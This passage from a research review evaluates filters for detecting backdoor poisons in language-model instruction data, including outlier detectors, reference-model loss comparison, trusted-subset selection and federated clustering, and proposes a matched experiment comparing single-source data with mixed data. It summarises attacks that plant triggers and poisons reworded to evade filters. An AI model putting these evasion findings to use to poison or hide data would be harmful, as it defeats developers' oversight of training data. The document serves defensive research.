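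A local outlier detector compares each example with the data around it, so it needs no source labels. It starts from the distance dₖ(x) between example x and its k-th nearest neighbour in the model's representations. One simple detector uses this distance as the score. Another, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), divides it by the same distance for each neighbour and averages the results:

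SLOF(x) = (1/k) · Σ dₖ(x)/dₖ(o), where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of x.

A score near 1 means that the region around x is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. If code examples are widely spaced, the numerator and denominator are both large, so code does not automatically score high.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (ICLR 2025) provides the strongest evidence that outlier detection can work on varied data. The researchers studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. They used CC3M, the web dataset that lost so many clean pairs in TraceGuard's mixed test, along with CC12M, a larger web collection, and RedCaps, a set of Reddit images and captions. In their main experiments, they poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data. Local detectors such as SLOF separated poisoned from clean pairs well, while earlier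 backdoor filters failed.

These datasets contain images of almost anything, so variety alone does not defeat an outlier filter. But most of the attacks suited local detectors because they put a strong trigger into many images and paired those images with the attacker's text. The trained model responded strongly to the trigger, which moved the poisoned images away from the clean images they otherwise resembled. The detectors were less successful against clean-label attacks and with ViT-B/16, one of the larger image encoders.

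The poisons were also rare within each group of examples the detector compared. In a random batch of 1,024 pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.1% gives about one poison on average, and a rate of 0.01% gives about one in every ten batches. At these rates, a poison has almost no other poisons nearby, so its nearest neighbours are clean examples some distance away. At a rate of 10%, the same batch would have about 102 poisons, which could be each other's nearest neighbours and make their region look dense.

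The study found this effect at higher poisoning rates. One detector estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, or how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Its AUROC at 10% poison was 0.0, so it ranked every poisoned example below every clean one. Other local detectors still worked at that rate, but only after the researchers increased k so that neighbourhoods reached beyond the poisoned group. A developer who does not know the poisoning rate would have to guess k.

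The earlier two-source example shows how local comparison could help where spectral signatures failed. The dataset had 10,000 examples, including 100 poisons and 2,000 clean examples from a second source. A random batch of 1,000 would contain about ten poisons and 200 clean examples from the second source. With k = 16, most of those clean examples would have neighbours from the same source, but a poison's sixteenth neighbour would usually have to be clean.

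Whether the poison then gets a high score depends on the number of dimensions. The example places the poisoned and clean averages 6 apart, with a variance of 1 in every direction. In ten dimensions, two clean examples from the same source are typically about 4.5 apart, while a poisoned and a clean example are about 7.5 apart. In 1,000 dimensions, these distances are 44.7 and 45.1, so the difference almost disappears. This is one reason the detector works only if the trigger strongly affects the representation.

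Some legitimate examples are also outliers under local comparison. On average, one of the 240 hardcoded examples in Tülu 3 would appear in about every four batches of 1,024. Most of them would therefore have no similar examples in their batch, like the rare poisons. Larger batches would give both the hardcoded examples and the poisons more neighbours of their own kind.

An instruction-data attack with a strong, rare trigger and a fixed response might resemble the attacks on CLIP closely enough for a local detector to work. The fluent refusals and diluted number lists described earlier lack a dominant feature of this kind. The results from image-text data are therefore encouraging for detecting crude backdoors in a mixture, but they give little evidence about detecting poisons that blend in with ordinary examples.

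### Subtracting a reference model's loss

A loss filter could cancel out an example's ordinary difficulty by comparing the trained model's loss with that of a reference model. One possible score is

D(p, r) = L(p, r; θ_ref) − L(p, r; θ),

where θ stands for the weights of the model trained on the suspicious data and θ_ref for those of the reference model. A high value means that the trained model predicts the response much better than the reference does, as one would expect after it has learned a backdoor.

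The untuned model could serve as the reference. In the invented example from the section on loss filters, the typical loss fell by 1.7 on chat, 1.4 on mathematics and 2.7 on the poisons over six epochs. The poisons fell most, and mathematics no longer dominated the ranking. But after two epochs the falls were 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0, which put the poisons in the middle. Subtracting the reference loss removes much of the difference in difficulty, but the result still depends on which checkpoint is chosen.

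It also creates new outliers among legitimate examples. The hardcoded examples about the model's name and examples of an unfamiliar tool-call format would score very high, because only the tuned model has learned them.

A reference model tuned on clean data of the same kinds would avoid this problem. It would also learn the name and the format, so only the poison would produce a large difference. But the developer would need trustworthy examples from every part of the mixture. If the reference model's tuning data included no Thai, for example, clean Thai responses would look suspicious.

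There seems to be no published test of loss subtraction as a poison filter for instruction data. The closest recent work audits finished models instead. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, study poisons that insert the same name, sentence or type of content into responses for one task, without a separate trigger. Their method has two stages:

1. Give the base model and the tuned model the same prompts from 141 tasks, and measure how far their predictions for the next token differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest average difference.
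2. Sample responses from both models on those tasks. Report poisoning if a word or phrase that never appears in the base model's responses recurs in at least 60% of the tuned model's responses to a task. The phrase must also contain a word that is absent from the prompt.

The second stage is necessary because harmless tuning also changes a model's predictions, and the first stage always returns three tasks, even for a clean model. Across 216 poisoned models, detection tended to succeed when the attack was strong. The method produced few false alarms on clean models.

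The training data in the main test combined 50 clean examples from each of 20 tasks with 10 to 50 poisoned examples. But none of the clean examples came from the poisoned task, so the attacker supplied all the training examples for it. In a large mixture, thousands of clean examples might teach the same task and change the model's predictions for legitimate reasons. Sun and colleagues also assume that the auditor's list includes the poisoned task.

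CleanGen, a defence applied during generation, gives some evidence that a clean reference can expose a backdoor. It replaces a token when the suspicious model gives it at least 20 times the probability that a reference model does. A factor of 20 corresponds to a difference of about 3.0 in the loss on that token.

Liu and colleagues tested CleanGen on Llama 2 models tuned on Alpaca with 1% of the data poisoned. It reduced the success rates of two attacks from 90% and 99% to zero without lowering the quality score on clean inputs. CleanGen relies on a second model as a reference, which in this test was a copy tuned on clean data. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the developer has a trusted reference model suited to the task. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes CleanGen's success to the reference model.

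A data filter could compare individual tokens in the same way. A difference of 3.0 on one token adds only 0.01 to D when averaged over a 300-token response. Scoring each response by its largest token difference would preserve that difference, although long clean responses would also be more likely to contain a large one. RFTC compares wording using a reference model, which also needs clean data that cover every source.

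### Finding a trusted subset

Many defences assume that the developer already has trusted data. BaDLoss, for instance, needs 250 clean examples for its reference loss curves. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five image defences with a few poisoned examples in the trusted set.

| Defence | Measure | Poisons in trusted set | Result with clean set | Result with contaminated set |
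|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisons found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUROC for finding poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 30 of 1,000 | 19% | 63% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 8 of 1,000 | 13% | 82% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91% | 82% |

The defences differ greatly in their sensitivity to contamination in the trusted set. MW-Net tolerated 20 mislabelled images out of 100 with a moderate loss, while a single poisoned image made the Frequency Detector useless. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one poison, so choosing a trusted set at random is risky.

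Choosing the examples with the lowest outlier scores did not reliably exclude poisoned data. In one test, Zeng and colleagues took a class with 10% clean-label poison and chose the 100 images closest to a reconstructed typical image of the class, but all 100 were poisoned.

Human inspectors also missed many poisons. Forty-eight people recruited from data-labelling companies inspected image sets with 10% poison. They found about 92% of the poisons that changed only the label, but missed over 86% of those that changed only the image. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. Reviewers of instruction data would probably have similar trouble with well-written clean-label poisons.

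Meta-Sift instead looks for a subset that predicts the remainder badly. A model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned data, because the poisons have wrong labels or unusual features. The ideal method would choose the subset B that maximises

Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over all examples z outside B,

where θ(B) is the model obtained by training on B. The subset must also contain at least as much of the data as the developer assumes to be clean.

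Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift uses a small network to give each example a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. The method alternates between updating this network and the main model during one pass over the data, then repeats this with different random seeds. It applies the resulting models to randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, averages the weights and selects the highest-weighted images in each class.

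On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images this way, or 2% of the dataset, and found no poison among them under any of 12 attacks. Meta-Sift also selected completely clean sets from three ten-class parts of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The Frequency Detector found 88.5% of the poisons from one attack when given a selected set, 89.3% when given a truly clean set, and 44.9% when given a random selection from the poisoned data.

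Meta-Sift needs to identify only some of the clean data, so its task is easier than a deletion filter's. The task gets harder as the trusted set grows. On the road-sign dataset GTSRB, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10% of the data, when the attacker had changed labels. When the attacker had changed only the images, precision stayed high up to about 2,000 selected images.

The objective does not distinguish poison from an unfamiliar domain. A model trained on chat, mathematics and safety data may have a high loss on code, so leaving out all the code could satisfy the objective better than leaving out 100 poisoned examples. For images, selecting equal numbers from each class prevents the method from dropping a whole class. A developer could likewise select equal numbers from each source in a mixture, but that would again require reliable source labels.

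The selected examples may also be too typical to calibrate a threshold, even if none are poisoned. If Meta-Sift chose only from the lower-scoring half of the clean chat data, a threshold that flags 5% of the selected examples would flag about 52% of all clean chat examples.

### Clustering within clients and across them

Federated instruction tuning lets several organisations, or clients, train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each client can be treated as a source, so this setting seems close to within-source filtering. Some defences discard the entire update from a suspicious client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) found that two such defences worked while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data but failed once most did. If many sources each contain a little poisoned data, a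 defence has to find the individual examples.

ProtegoFed, published in March 2026, does this by combining local and shared information:

1. Each client computes a gradient for every example, applies the same kind of cosine transform as GraCeFul and clusters the results. If the clusters are poorly separated, it treats all its data as clean.
2. The client sends the server the centre of its largest cluster.
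3. The server clusters these centres and averages those in the largest group to obtain a global centre.
4. Each client adds the global centre to its own data, clusters again and keeps only the cluster that contains this centre.

The last two steps help when most of one client's data is poisoned, which makes its largest cluster the wrong one to keep. In the most uneven setting, they raised recall from about 50% to nearly 100%.

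Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested ProtegoFed on WebQA, FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, with four attacks on each. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, ProtegoFed found all the poisoned examples in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, 99.4% in one and 92% in the other. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 16. GraCeFul, which each client ran separately, found between 68% and 100% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, filtering with ProtegoFed lowered the trained model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the researchers do not report how many clean examples it deleted.

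The clients' clean data were fairly similar because each experiment divided one question-answering dataset, such as FreebaseQA, among 25 clients. No experiment gave code to one client and conversation to another. The settings meant to represent uneven data varied the share of poisoned examples. In one, each client's share was chosen at random between 0 and 40%, and in another it could exceed 50%.

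With such clients, the global centre could cause the same errors as a pooled threshold. If most clients had mathematics data, the server would probably place the centre among mathematics gradients and ignore the centres from code and chat. A client with code would then add this mathematics centre to its data and keep whichever cluster the centre joined, even if that cluster was a small group of unusual programs or the poison itself. A separate global centre for each domain might prevent this, but the server would need to know which clients share a domain.

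## How to compare a filter on one source and on a mixture

Researchers have tested nearly all of these filters on one dataset or one task at a time. The table compares the main evaluations.

| Test | Clean data | Sources | Poison rate | Examples ranked | Clean-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, loss | Sentiment and toxicity labels | 10 | 2% | Pooled | None found |
| Cui and colleagues, CUBE | Film reviews | 1 | 10% | Within each label | None found |
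| Layek and colleagues, perplexity | Hindi classification | 1 at a time | 10% | Within each dataset | None found |
| Rubel and colleagues, loss | Python files | 1 | 2% | Whole dataset | None found |
| Fortier and colleagues, activation clustering | Speech, four tasks | 3 | 5–7.5% | Within each task | None found |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, RFTC | Translation, question answering | 1 at a time | 1–5% | Within each dataset | Yes |
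| Zhao, Xu and colleagues, GradSentry | Question answering | 1 at a time | 10%, also 1–90% | Within each dataset | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, perplexity and loss | Exam questions, tweets, sensitive requests | 3 tasks | 2–10% | Within each task | None found |
| Furukawa and Oprea, text anomaly detectors | Mathematics | 1 | 2% | Whole dataset | None found |
| *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, local detectors | Web images with text | 1 at a time | 0.01–10% | Within random batches | None found |
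| Li, Xiao and colleagues, TraceGuard | Images with text | 4 | 0% | Pooled | Yes |

Only two of these tests clearly ranked examples from several sources together. Wan and colleagues pooled ten datasets, but every response was a short label, and they did not run the filter on any of the ten alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues compared single sources with a mixture, but the data contained no poison, so they could not measure recall. No published study, at least among recent papers, appears to run the same filter on the same poisons in both a single-source instruction dataset and a mixture.

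Comparing the table's rows cannot fill this gap, because they differ in attack, filter, dataset size and poison rate. Fendley and colleagues also note that few poisoning metrics are standard across tasks.

### Why the poison rate matters

A filter's precision falls as the poison rate falls, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. With 100% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is 92% when 10% of the data is poisoned and 50% when 1% is. This probably explains much of GradSentry's lower F1 at low poison rates, since its recall stayed at 100%. Wu and colleagues compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, which is fine for measuring recall or AUROC but would greatly overstate precision in a real dataset.

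Recall can also change with the poison rate, especially for filters that need the poisons to form a visible group. Li, Xiao and colleagues tested TraceGuard on BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on image-text models, at several poison rates with the dataset size held fixed. The filter found every poison at a rate of 20%, but none at the four lower rates they tried between 0 and 5%, although it deleted 10% of the data each time.

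In the main test, however, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons at a poisoning rate of only about 0.3%, judging by the published deletion figures. The other test used new samples of clean and poisoned data, so recall evidently depends on the sample as well as the poisoning rate. A comparison between one source and a mixture therefore needs several random samples.

### A nearly constant number of poisons

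Realistic poison rates may be very low, because attackers do not seem to need many more poisons when the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens in the main runs, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents included. The attack, which was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

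The researchers found the same pattern when fine-tuning models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data had little effect. Results were similar with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times as large needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach that rate.

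These experiments varied the size of the clean data much more than its diversity. The clean examples in the German experiment were English questions and answers from two datasets. The experiments with harmful requests always included one clean refusal for each poisoned example. The contrast between the two may have helped the attack, since Clarke and colleagues found that some poisons work only alongside clean examples of the same task and format.

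The figure of 250 refers to pretraining documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, so it is not an estimate of how many instruction examples an attacker needs. It is still useful for illustrating the effect of dataset size. Suppose a filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on two datasets with 250 poisons each, one about the size of Alpaca and the other about the size of Tülu 3.

| Clean examples | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
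|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 225 | 2,600 | 8% | 0.43% |
| 940,000 | 225 | 47,000 | 0.5% | 0.024% |

The filter separates poisoned from clean examples equally well in both datasets. Its precision is lower on the second dataset only because that dataset has 18 times as many clean examples, and it would be just as low if they were all in Alpaca's style. A researcher who compared Alpaca with the whole of Tülu 3 could easily mistake this effect of size for an effect of diversity, so a fair test must use datasets of equal size.

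### A matched experiment

To compare a filter on one source and on a mixture, a researcher can start with 5,000 clean chat examples and 200 poisons designed to fit among them. The researcher then adds 15,000 clean examples, either from the same chat source or from three other sources.

| Dataset | Clean chat | Clean mathematics, code and safety | Poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small single source | 5,000 | none | 200 |
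| Full single source | 20,000 | none | 200 |
| Mixture | 5,000 | 5,000 each | 200 |

The two larger datasets are the same size and contain the same poisons, so both have a poison rate of about 1%. They differ only in the 15,000 added examples.

Poisons make up about 4% of the chat examples in the mixture but only 1% of the full single-source dataset. A clustering filter might find them more easily at 4%, which could hide some of the harm from mixing. The small dataset also has about 4% poison, so comparing it with the mixture shows the effect of adding the other sources while keeping the chat data the same.

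The researcher should repeat the experiment with the poisons in mathematics, code and safety. In the invented four-source mixture, pooling hid poisons in chat and mathematics but exposed those in code, so someone who tested only code would have concluded that mixing helps detection.

On the mixture, each filter should run once with a single threshold for all the data and once with a separate threshold for each source. Every threshold should be set on held-out clean data to give a 5% false-positive rate. Filters that choose their own threshold, such as GradSentry, should also run with that threshold, because that is how a developer would use them. The results should include the false-positive rate for each source as well as overall.

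The clean-only test uses the mixture and the four full single-source datasets, all without poisoned examples. The researcher should test every source alone, which the TraceGuard study did not do for CIRR.

### Retraining

Only retraining shows whether the poisons a filter misses are enough for the attack to work. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate in the German experiment, the number of poisons needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 90 at the lowest setting to 20 at the highest. All models in the comparison should therefore use the same learning rate, number of training steps and shuffling method.

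The researcher should also measure the attack success rate without a filter on every dataset, because the same number of poisoned examples can produce attacks of different strength. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The model answered 58.7% of triggered prompts in German when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but none when all of them were. The mixture has only a quarter as many clean chat examples as the full single-source dataset, so a chat poison might be weaker there even before filtering. A low success rate after filtering could then make the filter look better than it is.

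Measuring lost skills requires a different baseline, a model trained on all the clean data and none of the poison. When Li, Xiao and colleagues removed only the poisons of an attack called Shadowcast, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 90% to 70%, apparently because the poisoned examples had also helped the model with its ordinary task. If we compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, we would wrongly attribute this loss to the deletion of clean data.

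Fendley and colleagues allow for several measures of clean performance instead of a single accuracy score. For this mixture, the researcher could use separate benchmarks for chat, mathematics, code and refusing only harmful requests. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* found that deleting a tenth of the poisoned CC3M dataset had no significant effect on clean performance, so a high false-positive rate does not necessarily reduce performance.

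Another useful control is to delete as many examples at random as the filter removed. For BadCLIP++, the attack success rate was 89% after random deletion and 4% after TraceGuard, so the choice of examples mattered.

For one filter and four sources, the full comparison requires 33 training sets:

- **Single-source data (16 sets):** for each source, one clean set and three poisoned versions (unfiltered, filtered and randomly reduced).
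- **Mixture (17 sets):** one clean set and, for each placement of the poisons, four versions (unfiltered, filtered with each kind of threshold and randomly reduced).

With three random seeds, this comes to 99 fine-tuning runs on about 20,000 examples each. That seems feasible for a research group, given that Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. Repeated runs are important because results can vary a lot between seeds. In the TraceGuard study, one attack's success rate without filtering averaged 34% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

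### Poisons adapted to the filter

The experiment should include attackers who know which filter the developer uses. They can rewrite the poisoned examples to lower their scores, but this may also weaken the attack. Li, Xiao and colleagues changed both the images and the wording of the BadCLIP++ poisoned examples. This reduced TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without filtering from 87% to 8%.

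The filter did worse against another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor. Using two alternative wordings reduced recall from 100% to 13%, while the attack's average success rate without filtering rose from 26% to 34%. After filtering, the reworded attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the original version.

In a mixture, the attacker can also choose the source where the poisons are hardest to detect. The researcher should therefore report the lowest recall among the four sources as well as the average. The researcher should also adapt the poisons separately to the single-source dataset and the mixture, with equal effort for each, because unequal effort could by itself explain a difference in recall.

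The poisons should also survive ordinary data preparation, because developers often use language models to rewrite examples. When Wu and colleagues had three models paraphrase poisoned exam questions, rare-token triggers disappeared completely, but triggers based on the answer options' format or on the topic of AI remained in at least 99.5% of the questions.

### Which results would settle the question

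Diversity itself harms detection if, at the same overall false-positive rate, a filter with a pooled threshold finds fewer of the same poisoned examples in the mixture than in the full single-source dataset, averaged over the four placements. If recall falls for some placements but rises equally for others, mixing makes some sources easier to attack and others harder, but average recall doesn't change.

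Setting a separate threshold within each source helps explain any loss of recall on the mixture. If this restores recall, the loss came from comparing scores across sources, and a developer with reliable source labels can avoid it. If recall stays lower, and results on the small dataset rule out the higher share of poison among chat examples as the cause, the other sources have probably changed the scores themselves, as they can with loss filters and spectral signatures.

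An example has the same GPT-2 perplexity in both datasets, so thresholds set within each source should give the same recall, apart from sampling error. A larger difference would suggest a mistake in the set-up.

The results would refute the claim that diversity does harm, for the filters and poisons tested, if pooled recall were about the same in both datasets for every placement and no source lost far more clean examples in the mixture than alone in the clean-only test. With 200 poisons, a single recall figure has a standard error of roughly two to four percentage points, so small differences would mean little. The filter would still have poor precision on a mixture as large as Tülu 3, but because of the number of clean examples. Separate thresholds would not fix this, and the developer would need a score with a much lower false-positive rate.
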